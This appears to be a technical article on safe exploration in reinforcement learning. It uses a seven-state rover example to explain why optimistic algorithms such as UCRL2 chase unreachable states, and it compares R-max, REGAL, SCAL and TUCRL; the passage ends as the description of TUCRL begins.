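# Safe exploration by learning agents when the reachable set of states is unknown

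## What an agent may not know about its states

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. At first the agent does not know what its actions do, so it has to try some whose results it cannot predict. If an action goes badly in a simulator, the agent can start over, but a robot on another planet cannot.

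Researchers usually give the agent a list of possible states and then prove that it will learn to act well. Many of these proofs require that the agent can travel from any listed state to any other, which is often not true in practice. Some listed states may be unreachable, and an agent that keeps looking for them can lose reward without limit. Others may be reachable but impossible to leave, so one careless step can permanently end the agent's learning.

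### The model and its estimates

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment with a set of $S$ states, a set of $A$ actions, the probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the average rewards $r(s,a)$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Under a fixed policy, the environment behaves as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Exploration means taking an action to learn from it, even when another action looks more rewarding.

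The agent starts without $p$ and $r$, and it learns them by counting. If it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times, its estimate $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of those tries that ended in $s'$. A confidence interval puts a margin of error around the estimate: it is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with a chosen high probability $1-\delta$. In 2008 Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, treated as plausible at step $t$ every set of transition probabilities $\tilde p$ with

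$$\lVert \tilde p(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\,\log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}.$$

The left side sums the differences over all possible next states. The right side shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so halving the margin takes roughly four times as much data.

Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the margin excludes nothing until it drops below 2. In an environment with 7 states and 2 actions, at step 1,000 and with $\delta=0.1$, that takes 260 tries of the same action in the same state. The margin also never reaches zero, so an agent that has tried an action ten thousand times without landing in $s'$ still has no proof that the action never leads there. This causes problems for optimistic algorithms, which act as if the environment were the most rewarding one that the intervals allow.

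### A rover with seven states

The following map is small enough to check by hand. A rover has a list of seven states, numbered 0 to 6, and lands in state 6.

```
6 → 0
0 ⇄ 1 → 2 → 3 → 0
3 → 4        (pit, no exit)
5            (nothing leads here)
```

The rover can drive both ways between states 0 and 1, but only one way from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 0, perhaps because of loose slopes. It can also move from state 3 into state 4, a pit that it can never leave. The list of states includes state 5, but no move leads to it. State 6 leads to 0, but no move leads back to 6. Every move always succeeds. The rover earns 1 for each step that it begins in state 3, where the interesting rocks are, and 0 for every other step.

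A state is reachable if some policy enters it with positive probability from the agent's starting state. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) calls such a state "accessible" and formally requires a policy and a number of steps $k$ such that the probability of being in the state after exactly $k$ steps is above zero. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. From site 6, the rover can reach sites 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but not site 5.

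Unreachable states like state 5 are hard to keep off a list, though they may look like clerical errors. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The usual state list pairs every position from −1.2 to 0.6 with every velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. But a car at the left edge cannot be moving right, because it would have had to gather speed from further left, where there is no track. The paper's other example is the video game Breakout, where a brick wall with a hole in its middle is a valid image but never occurs in a game that begins with a full wall.

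A communicating set is a set of states in which the agent can get from each state to every other under some policy. States 0 to 3 form one, because the loop 0→1→2→3→0 passes through all of them. A state is transient if, whatever the policy, the agent visits it only finitely many times. Site 6 is transient because the rover spends one step there.

| State | Ways in | Ways out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
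| 0, 1, 2, 3 | from each other; 0 also from 6 | to each other; 3 also to 4 | reachable, one communicating set |
| 4 | from 3 | none | reachable, impossible to leave |
| 5 | none | irrelevant | unreachable |
| 6 | none | to 0 | starting state, transient |

Pit 4 is absorbing, but the term needs a careful definition. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, defines absorption as entry into a state from which no sequence of actions leads back to the initial states. Under that definition, every site on the rover's map except site 6 is absorbing, because the rover can never drive back to where it landed. Yet leaving the landing site does no harm as long as the rover can return to the loop from 0 to 3, so a definition of "irreversible" has to specify the right states to return to.

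### Classes of environment

An MDP is communicating if all its states form one communicating set. It is weakly communicating if it consists of one closed communicating set, meaning one that no action leads out of, and possibly some states that are transient under every policy. In a multichain MDP, the general case, the agent may end up in one of several regions with no path between them.

States 0 to 3 of the rover's map, without the move into the pit, form a communicating MDP. Adding site 6 makes the map weakly communicating. Adding the pit means it is no longer weakly communicating, because the set 0 to 3 is no longer closed and the rover can end up permanently in a second region. Adding state 5 makes the map multichain even without the pit, though the rover could never notice the difference. This is because Fruit and colleagues treat an unreachable state as one that leads only to itself,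 and hence as a communicating set with a single member.

In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) explain that an agent in a communicating or weakly communicating MDP can always undo a mistake, apart from passing through transient states. In other multichain MDPs, a decision may confine the agent to a worse region permanently. Their example is a steep slope that a machine can descend but not climb.

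Authors define the classes of MDPs differently. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses "multichain" and "general" interchangeably, so every MDP counts as multichain. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) likewise treats ergodic, unichain, weakly communicating and multichain MDPs as successively larger classes. (In a unichain MDP, every deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states.) For an agent that might get stuck, the relevant MDPs are multichain and not weakly communicating. The use of "ergodic" is even less consistent. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) calls an MDP ergodic if every policy keeps returning to all the states. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an MDP ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, which most authors call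 communicating. The rover's loop is ergodic only in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, since a rover that shuttles between 0 and 1 never returns to state 2.

That shuttling rover also illustrates why the definition of a transient state includes the words "whatever the policy", since many more states may be transient under one particular policy. Lee and Ryu rely on the fact that the same states are transient, and the same states recur, under every policy that gives each action some positive probability, however small. On the rover's map, states 0 to 3 are transient under every such policy, and a rover that keeps making occasional random moves forever falls into the pit with probability one. If it takes the pit move on 1% of its visits to state 3, it survives 100 visits with probability 0.37 and 500 visits with probability 0.007.

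*REVERSAL-BENCH* gives the general form of this calculation, an infinite product of the chances of surviving each step, and concludes that an agent without resets inevitably gets trapped whenever it cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. That conclusion is too strong, because when each risk is below one, the product is zero only if the risks add up to infinity. For example, a rover that takes the pit move with probability $1/n^2$ on its $n$th visit to state 3, starting with the second visit, survives forever with probability one half. To do better, it would have to know which move to avoid, and without outside information it could learn that only by falling.

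### Gain, bias, diameter and regret

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step:

$$g^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E^\pi_s\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The best gain from a state, $g^*(s)$, is the largest that any policy achieves. The rover's best policy drives the loop and earns 1 every four steps, a gain of 1/4. In a weakly communicating MDP the best gain is the same from every starting state. On the rover's full map it is 1/4 from states 0 to 3 and from site 6, but 0 from the pit. Yu and Heidt set out the pair of classical equations for such cases:

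$$g^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g^*(s'),$$
$$g^*(s)+h(s)=\max_{a\in A_*(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

$A_*(s)$ contains only the actions that attain the maximum in the upper equation, which are those that keep the best region reachable. The lower equation then selects among them by reward. In state 3, the move into the pit does not attain that maximum, so it is excluded no matter how large its one-off reward.

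Gain ignores how well the agent does on the way to its long-run rate. The bias records that:

$$h^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb E^\pi_s\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t-g^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where, for a policy that runs in a cycle, the limit is that of the running average. It is the total reward that the agent collects above or below its long-run rate. For the rover's loop the bias is −3/8 at state 0, then −1/8, 1/8 and 3/8 at states 1, 2 and 3, and −5/8 at site 6. The bias span is the gap between the highest and the lowest value under the optimal policy,

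$$\mathrm{sp}(h^*)=\max_s h^*(s)-\min_s h^*(s),$$

and in plain terms it is the most that a good starting place can be worth over a bad one. Among states 0 to 3 the span is 3/4. With site 6 it is 1. The reading holds only where the gain is the same everywhere: the cost of starting in the pit grows with every step, and no bias value captures it.

Auer and colleagues introduced the diameter as a measure of how hard an environment is to get around in:

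$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb E\big[T(s'\mid \pi,s)\big],$$

where $T(s'\mid\pi,s)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. It is the longest expected trip when the agent uses the fastest policy for each trip. From 0 the rover needs 1, 2 and 3 steps to reach states 1, 2 and 3. From 1 it needs 1 step to 0, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. From 2 it needs 1 step to 3, 2 to 0 and 3 to 1, and from 3 it needs 1, 2 and 3 steps to reach 0, 1 and 2. The longest of these trips takes 3 steps, so the diameter of states 0 to 3 is 3. If the wheels slipped on half of the attempts to drive from 1 to 2, leaving the rover where it was, that move would take 2 steps on average and the diameter would rise to 4.

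The diameter of the whole map is infinite because no policy leads out of state 4, none leads into state 5, and none leads back to state 6. Any one of these would be enough. *Logarithmic regret bounds for continuous-time average-reward Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that an MDP with finitely many states has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating.

The span is a gentler measure. Bartlett and Tewari proved that in any weakly communicating MDP

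$$h^*(s_2)-h^*(s_1)\;\le\; g^*\cdot \mathbb E\big[T(s_2\mid\pi,s_1)\big]$$

for every policy $\pi$. The idea is that an agent in $s_1$ can always travel to $s_2$ first and then act as it would have acted from there, so being in the worse place costs it at most the travel time multiplied by the gain. With rewards between 0 and 1 it follows that the span never exceeds the diameter. From state 0 to state 3 the rover travels 3 steps, 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, and that is exactly the gap between the two biases. Once site 6 joins the loop the diameter is infinite and the span is still only 1. Bartlett and Tewari's own example has two states, the better of which the agent can enter but not leave. It enters with probability $\epsilon$ per try and gains $\alpha$ more reward per step once there. The span is $\alpha/\epsilon$, which for $\alpha=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ is a mere 0.1, and again the diameter is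 infinite.

Regret is the reward that the agent loses by having to learn:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=T g^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $g^*$ is the best gain from the agent's starting state. An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, for then its average reward approaches the best possible. Diameter and span matter because they appear in the guarantees. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, give an algorithm whose regret, up to logarithmic factors, has a leading term of $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,SAT}$, which is the best possible, and which does not need the span in advance. An earlier tractable algorithm had the same leading term, but only for $T$ beyond $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. On the rover's loop plus landing site that is about $10^{34}$ steps. The corresponding figure for the new algorithm,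 $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2S^3A$, is 250 (both figures leave out constants and logarithms).

A rover that drives the loop from the moment it lands never has a regret above 1. One that drives into the pit at state 4 on its first lap has a regret of $T/4-1$, or 249 after 1,000 steps. One that shuttles between states 0 and 1 forever, looking for a hidden road to state 5, has a regret of $T/4$, or 250. The two failures are almost equally bad by this measure, but the shuttling rover can return to the loop at any time, having lost only the time it spent searching, while the rover in the pit can never return.

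Some guarantees hold in every MDP, pits included, because they use a different yardstick. The γ-regret, which Zamir and colleagues also study, compares the agent's reward at each step with the best discounted value available from the state where the agent now stands:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big((1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s_t)-r_t\big).$$

Here $V^*_\gamma(s)$ is the largest expected total reward from $s$ when a reward $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k$. From the bottom of the pit the best available value is zero, and the rover earns zero, so it has no further γ-regret after the fall. The step that took it over the edge adds none either. An agent can therefore have low γ-regret even if it lost all future reward early on.

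### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know how its actions work, which states it can reach, or which states are safe. If it knows all the transition probabilities, it can work out which states are reachable, but knowing which states are reachable doesn't give it the probabilities. Yu and Heidt's algorithms, for example, take as input the graph of which states each action can lead to, without probabilities. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to determine which states are safe. The agent can learn from the graph that no action leads out of pit 4, but not that state 2 is hot enough to crack the camera.

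Much of the work on safe exploration concerns only an agent's uncertainty about which states are safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover that knows exactly where each move leads but does not know each state's safety value, which must stay above a threshold. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random moves with known probabilities. Its robot may enter a state only if the state is harmless, the robot can reach it through safe states, and the robot can get back. A pit with a soft floor meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because the robot cannot climb out.

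Conversely, an agent may know what harm is but not what its actions do. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes that the constraint defining the allowed states is known and the environment's dynamics are unknown. Every policy the agent tries during learning, including the final one, must satisfy the constraint. The agent must also keep satisfying it at every later step, so stopping just short of a forbidden state is not enough. Moldovan and Abbeel need no list of harmful states. They define a policy as safe if the agent can return home with at least a chosen probability whenever the experimenters recall it.

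| Work | How actions work | Which states the agent can reach | Which states are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | unknown | assumed: all of them | not considered |
| Fruit and colleagues | unknown | unknown | not considered |
| Yu and Heidt | graph known, odds unknown | known | not considered |
| Turchetta and colleagues | known, no randomness | follows from the moves | unknown |
| Shinde and colleagues | known odds | follows from the moves | unknown |
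| *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* | unknown | unknown | constraint known |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | unknown, with a prior belief | unknown | safe means able to return home |

Methods that treat one column as unknown usually assume something else. Turchetta and colleagues and Shinde and colleagues both start the agent inside a set of states already known to be safe. Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent starts in a communicating set and can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Site 6 breaks this assumption for exactly one step, after which the rover is at 0 and the assumption holds. The pit breaks it permanently, because the rover can get from 0 to 4 but not back. The guarantee from Fruit and colleagues holds on a map that includes state 5, but not on one that includes pit 4.

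## Why optimistic agents chase states they cannot reach

Most of the optimistic algorithms in this section are modeled on UCRL2, which Auer and colleagues designed for communicating MDPs. UCRL2 works well when the agent can travel between any two listed states, but it fails on the rover's map because the map lists state 5, which no move leads to. The pit, state 4, causes a different failure, so suppose for now that the designers remove it and the move into it from the map. Six states remain: the loop from 0 to 3, the landing site 6 and the unreachable state 5.

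### UCRL2 step by step

UCRL2 divides time into episodes and follows one policy throughout each. The agent does not return to its starting state between episodes. At step $t_k$, when episode $k$ begins, the algorithm does the following.

1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, where each try led, and how much reward it brought. From these counts it computes the estimates $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ and $\hat r(s,a)$.
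2. It puts a margin around each estimate. The margin for transitions is the one given earlier. The margin for the average reward is $\sqrt{7\log(2SAt_k/\delta)\,/\,(2\max\{1,N(s,a)\})}$.
3. It collects every MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within the margins. These are the plausible MDPs, and with high probability the true one is among them.
4. It looks for the plausible MDP in which the best policy has the highest gain, and adopts that policy.
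5. It follows the policy until the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then a new episode begins.

The last rule limits the number of episodes to $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$. With the four states of the rover's loop and two actions, that is at most 159 episodes in a million steps.

Step 4 is the hard one, because there are infinitely many plausible MDPs. Auer and colleagues solve it with extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes the largest total reward that the agent can collect in one step, then in two steps, and so on. The extended version also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities at each step:

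$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{\tilde r(s,a)+\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big\},\qquad u_0(s)=0.$$

Here $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the highest plausible reward, and $p$ ranges over all the distributions within the margin around $\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)$. To find the inner maximum, the algorithm ranks the states by $u_i$, adds half the margin to the probability of the highest-ranked state, and subtracts the same amount from the lowest-ranked ones. If the rover has always landed in state 1 after driving from 0, and the margin is 0.2, the most favourable plausible distribution is a 90% chance of state 1 and a 10% chance of whichever state currently has the highest value. The computation stops when $u_{i+1}(s)-u_i(s)$ is the same for all states to within $1/\sqrt{t_k}$.

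For an MDP with diameter $D$, Auer and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

for every $T>1$ and every starting state. The proof relies on optimism. Since the true MDP is plausible, the optimistic gain is at least about as high as the true best gain, so the agent's loss in a step is at most the gap between the optimistic gain and what it actually earns. That gap comes mostly from errors in the transition probabilities. An error matters only as much as the states differ in value, and they cannot differ by more than $D$, for the same reason that the bias span cannot exceed the diameter. The margins shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and adding them up over all visits gives the $\sqrt T$.

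The constants in the bound are so large that on the rover's loop, with $D=3$ and $\delta=0.1$, it takes about 110 million steps for the bound to fall below $T/4$, the regret of a rover that earns nothing. Auer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on every MDP of a given size and diameter, so some dependence on size and diameter is unavoidable.

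### What happens at state 5

The rover never visits state 5, so its margins there never shrink. The highest plausible reward in state 5 is 1 per step, and in some plausible models the rover can stay there for ever. If the rover can get in, the best plausible gain is therefore 1, four times the true best gain.

The rule for the inner maximum always gives the rover some chance of reaching state 5. Suppose that by step 10 million the rover has made the same move a million times and has never landed in state 5. The margin is still about 0.04, so UCRL2 allows a 2% chance that the next try ends there, and at that rate the rover would need about 50 tries. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance, it would get there eventually. The gain is a long-run average, so the wait doesn't affect it, and the optimistic gain stays at 1 however much data the rover collects.

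Tighter margins do not help, because they still allow unseen transitions a probability above zero. Fruit and colleagues use a version of the algorithm, which they call UCRL, whose margin for an unseen transition shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. In the same situation, it allows such a transition a chance of about one in 2,800.

Every policy on this map has an optimistic gain of 1, so gain no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. The choice between them depends on how quickly each would get the rover into state 5 and how much reward it would forgo on the way. The rover's only real choice is whether to drive from state 1 back to 0 or on to 2. A trip around the loop takes four moves and forgoes 3 units of reward compared with state 5, while a shuttle between 0 and 1 takes two moves and forgoes 2. If the margins are equal, the loop looks better. But each trip around the loop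 shrinks the margins on its moves, while the margin on the move from 1 to 0 stays wide, so the shuttle eventually looks better.

The margins all shrink at the same rate, so the rover never gives up shuttling. A rough calculation that ignores the margins on rewards gives about one shuttle for every three loops, however long the rover drives. The rule for ending episodes makes that ratio swing by up to a factor of two either way, so the rover spends between 8% and 25% of its time shuttling and loses between 20,000 and 64,000 of a possible 250,000 units of reward per million steps. This regret is linear, but it does not contradict the theorem, because the map's diameter is infinite and so the bound is too.

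The landing site has the same effect. The rover spends one step at site 6 and cannot go back, so its estimates for that site will always rest on a single try. The most favourable plausible version of site 6 pays 1 and leads straight to state 5. UCRL2 would keep looking for a way back to site 6 even if the designers had removed state 5 from the list.

Extended value iteration converges as long as at least one plausible MDP is communicating. One always is, because the margins allow a small probability for every transition. The algorithm therefore converges without revealing that the true MDP is not communicating.

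### How hard it is to write a clean list

Unreachable states can be removed beforehand if the designer can identify them, which is easy for a map with six states. In Mountain Car, where the car cannot be moving right at the left edge of the track, Fruit and colleagues trace the boundary of the impossible region by starting the car at the left edge at zero speed and applying full acceleration. No car can be moving right faster than that at any given position. But this method requires knowledge of the physics, which the agent was supposed to learn, and they note that there may be more unreachable states on the other side of the boundary. In Breakout, a wall with a hole in the middle could be a valid starting position for another game, so whether it is unreachable depends on where the game begins and cannot be determined from the image alone.

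The same researchers tested the effect in 2018 on the taxi problem, a standard exercise in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Combining every taxi position, passenger position and destination gives 500 states, 100 of which are unreachable from any possible start. UCRL's regret grew linearly when the state list included all 500, but not when the 100 unreachable states were removed. The researchers had shrunk the confidence margins to a hundredth of their theoretical size, presumably so that the algorithm could learn something within the run. The theory's cautious constants alone therefore do not explain the linear growth.

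### Planning for a limited time

Fruit and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the agent acts for a known, finite number of steps and then starts again. Suppose the rover returns to state 0 after every 20 steps. Driving the loop earns a reward of 5, and any shuttle delays the loop by two steps and reduces that reward by at least 1. If the rover has a plausible chance of at most $q$ per move of landing in state 5, the most it can expect to gain there is $19q+18q+\dots+q=190q$. When $q$ is below 1/190, this gain is smaller than the reward lost by shuttling. A smaller chance of entering state 5 is therefore worth less when there are only 20 steps, whereas in the endless version a tiny chance is worth as much as a large one because the reward afterwards is unlimited.

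Resets keep an agent from chasing unreachable states only if the agent knows the horizon and uses it in its planning. The taxi problem has resets, but UCRL treats a reset as just another transition and plans for an unlimited future. Algorithms that explore only the states within a given number of steps also limit the search by time. A rover on another planet has no resets, so it cannot rely on them.

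### Stopping after a fixed number of visits

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents an older optimistic algorithm that does stop pursuing states it cannot reach. R-max adds to the model a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever, and at first assumes that every action in every state leads there with certainty. Once the agent has tried an action in a state $K_1$ times, R-max marks the pair as known and replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies, without adding a margin for error. If the rover has made a move $K_1$ times and never landed in state 5, the model gives that move zero probability of leading there. State 5 remains unknown and attractive, but no known move leads to it in the model, so the rover stops looking for a way there.

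The guarantee holds because, over the next $T$ steps, the agent either earns nearly as much as the best $T$-step policy or has a fair chance of trying an unknown pair. There are finitely many pairs, and each stays unknown for at most $K_1$ tries, so the second case can happen only a limited number of times. Once a rover has made all its moves often enough, it has no chance of trying an unknown pair, so it must be earning nearly as much as it can.

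The first cost is the size of $K_1$, which is roughly

$$K_1\approx\Big(\frac{4\,S\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^3.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is the loss per step that the designer accepts, and $T$ is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the best policy's average reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run value. The rover's loop takes 21 steps to settle within 0.05 of its gain. With $S=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the rover has to make every move about a trillion times before R-max uses the estimates. A programmer can require fewer repetitions, but then the theorem no longer applies.

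The loss also never goes to zero. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best return, so the rover might permanently lose up to 0.1 per step out of a possible 0.25. Part of that loss could come from a road that opens very rarely, since the agent may never see it open in $K_1$ tries and would then treat it as closed. Halving $\varepsilon$ would multiply $K_1$ by eight if the mixing time stayed the same, but the mixing time grows too. For the rover's loop it rises from 21 steps to 41, so $K_1$ grows about sixtyfold. Auer and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of this form gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best, even if the designer picks $\varepsilon$ to suit the length of the run, whereas UCRL2 achieves order $\sqrt T$ on a communicating MDP.

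R-max also needs the mixing time as an input. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest running it with $T=1$, then $T=2$ and so on, but a larger $T$ means a larger $K_1$, so pairs marked as known become unknown again and the agent resumes its search for state 5. Some reopening of known pairs seems hard to avoid if the agent's loss is to vanish. TUCRL, which Fruit and colleagues designed for state lists that include unreachable states, does this systematically by raising the required number of visits over time.

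### Limiting how much better one state can be

The search for state 5 goes on because UCRL2 sets no limit on how much better state 5 might be than the states the rover knows. Bartlett and Tewari proposed to set one, using the bias span. In the optimistic model, the span is huge: if the rover needs 50 tries to enter state 5 and forgoes most of a unit of reward on each, being in state 5 is worth some 40 units more than being in the loop. In the true environment the span is 1. (The theory covers weakly communicating MDPs, and state 5 fits in if we suppose that it leads to 0. Nothing the rover experiences depends on that.)

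Their algorithm REGAL replaces UCRL2's choice of the plausible MDP with the highest gain. It picks the plausible MDP $M$ that maximises

$$g^*(M)-C_k\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*(M)),$$

so a model pays a penalty for a large span. The regret bound that they prove is of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,S\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, with no diameter in it. Unfortunately the right penalty $C_k$ depends on how often the agent will visit each state during the coming episode, which nobody knows when the episode begins. A second version, REGAL.C, avoids the penalty and considers only models whose span is at most a number $H$. The designer has to supply $H$, and the regret then scales with $H$ in place of the true span.

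REGAL.C remained a theoretical algorithm, because nobody had an efficient way to solve its optimisation problem. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one with their algorithm SCAL. It takes a bound $c$ on the span and runs extended value iteration as UCRL2 does, but after each round it cuts off the high values:

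$$u(s)\;\leftarrow\;\min\Big\{u(s),\;\min_{x}u(x)+c\Big\}.$$

The optimistic value of any state can now exceed that of the worst state by at most $c$. (SCAL also alters the plausible models slightly to guarantee that the computation converges.) If a move has a plausible chance $q$ of leading to state 5, this adds at most $cq$ to the optimistic reward per step, and $cq$ goes to zero as the data accumulate. A finite horizon limits the effect in the same way, with the number of remaining steps in place of $c$.

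The rover ranks shuttling below the loop once $cq$ drops below 1/4. With UCRL2's margins for transitions, and ignoring the margins on rewards, this takes about 5,100 tries of each shuttle move by step 100,000 if $c=1$, the true span. If the designer sets $c=10$ to be safe, it takes about 670,000 tries by step 10 million. When $c$ is at least 1, SCAL's regret bound is of order $c\sqrt{\Gamma SAT}$ up to logarithms, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states a single action can lead to. Setting $c$ too high therefore keeps the rover shuttling for longer, but it does eventually stop.

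A $c$ that is too small is worse. In a two-state example from the SCAL paper, staying put earns 1/2 per step in the first state and 1 in the second, and moving between them earns nothing. The best policy is to move to the second state and stay there, with a gain of 1 and a span of 1. Setting $c=0.6$ rules that policy out. The best policy with a span of at most 0.6 leaves the second state with probability 1/4 at every step, only to make that state less valuable, and its gain is 0.6. Fruit and colleagues state that SCAL with too low a bound converges to the best policy within the bound, which can be arbitrarily worse than the true optimum, and they give no regret guarantee for that case. The designer also gets no obvious warning, since the agent's regret looks small when measured against the best policy the bound allows.

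Experiments comparing UCRL with SCAL used an environment with three states and a single choice between two actions, one of which looks promising only because it might lead to a state that the agent seldom or never sees. When the parameter controlling how often the agent reached that state was 0.005, UCRL kept trying to reach it until it had enough samples to see that the state was bad, and its regret grew in proportion to the diameter. When the parameter was 0, the state was unreachable and UCRL's regret grew linearly with time, while SCAL quickly found the best policy. The true span was about 1 in both cases. Unreachable states are therefore the extreme case of a more general weakness of optimism, which explores too much in pursuit of rare events.

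### Doing without the bound

Fruit and colleagues point out that knowing the span may be no easier than writing a clean list of states. Bartlett and Tewari had offered a third version, REGAL.D, which was meant to work without knowing the span. It sets the penalty to $c_0/\sqrt{2^j}$, where $c_0$ is a known constant and $2^j$ is a guess at the number of steps in the episode, and doubles the guess if the episode runs longer.

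Fruit and colleagues found an error in the proof. If a stretch of the episode actually lasts $\ell$ steps, the proof needs the quantity

$$c_0\sqrt{\ell}-\frac{c_0}{\sqrt{2^j}}\,\ell$$

to be zero or less, because the optimistic model's span multiplies it and that span may be enormous. If $\ell=2^j$ the two terms cancel. But the stretch can end early. With a guess of 64 steps and an actual length of 16, the quantity is $4c_0-2c_0=2c_0$, which is positive. The proof had replaced $\ell$ with $2^j$ in both terms, which is fine in the first but reverses the inequality in the second because of the minus sign.

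Repairing the proof requires a guarantee that stretches are not too short. The only certain lower bound on a stretch's length is 2 plus the smallest number of visits so far to any state-action pair. If the list of states includes an unreachable one, that bound stays at 2 because the state is never visited. Fruit and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the rule for ending episodes, but did not succeed. They conjecture that penalising the span may not be enough to learn in MDPs with infinite diameter. REGAL.D's regret bound has no valid proof, though the algorithm may still work.

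Posterior sampling has a similar problem, although it does not rely on optimism. It keeps a probability distribution over MDPs, draws one at random and follows its best policy. The regret bounds for it that Fruit and colleagues examine scale with the largest span of any MDP that the distribution includes. In their example, two states give rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent switches between them with an unknown probability $\theta$. The span is $1/(2\theta)$, so it is 500 at $\theta=0.001$ and grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches zero. Any smooth distribution over $\theta$ that includes values near zero therefore makes the bound infinite. Excluding such values beforehand again amounts to knowing a bound on the span.

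The 2018 SCAL paper left open whether an algorithm could work without the known bound. The 2026 algorithm of Zamir, Zurek and Chen, described earlier, does.

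## Ruling out transitions that are never observed

An agent with no bound on the span can still stop trying to reach unreachable states if it rules out individual transitions that it has never observed after many attempts. A rover that has driven from 0 to 1 thousands of times and always arrived in 1 can assume, for the time being, that this move never leads to state 5. The assumption has to be temporary because the rover can't tell a rare transition from an impossible one until the rare one happens. TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning), which Fruit and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way. The designer supplies the lists of states and actions, the largest possible reward and the confidence level $\delta$, but nothing about the span or the diameter.

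### Why the agent cannot ignore unvisited states

A simpler approach would be to run UCRL only on the states the agent has visited and add each new state when the agent reaches it. State 5 would then never enter the model, but the agent would also lose most of its reason to look for states that do exist.

The TUCRL paper gives an example with two states, $x$ and $y$. The agent starts in $x$. Action $d$ keeps it there and gives a reward of 1/2. Action $b$ gives no reward and moves the agent to $y$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise leaves it in $x$. Staying in $y$ gives a reward of 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the best policy repeats $b$ until the agent reaches $y$ and then stays there, for a gain of 1. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $y$ is unreachable and the best policy takes $d$ forever, for a gain of 1/2.

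Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1/10,000 and that the agent uses UCRL2's margins on its visited states alone. Its model contains only $x$, so $b$ appears to give no reward and never leave $x$. The agent tries $b$ only until the margin on its reward drops to about 1/2. With $\delta=0.1$, that takes about 255 tries in the first million steps, and the chance that any of them reaches $y$ is about 2.5%. The margin contains the logarithm of time, so the agent occasionally returns to $b$, but it would need about $10^{308}$ steps to make 10,000 tries. It loses half a unit of reward per step until it finds $y$.

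### The algorithm

TUCRL keeps UCRL2's division into episodes. When episode $k$ begins, at step $t_k$, it does the following.

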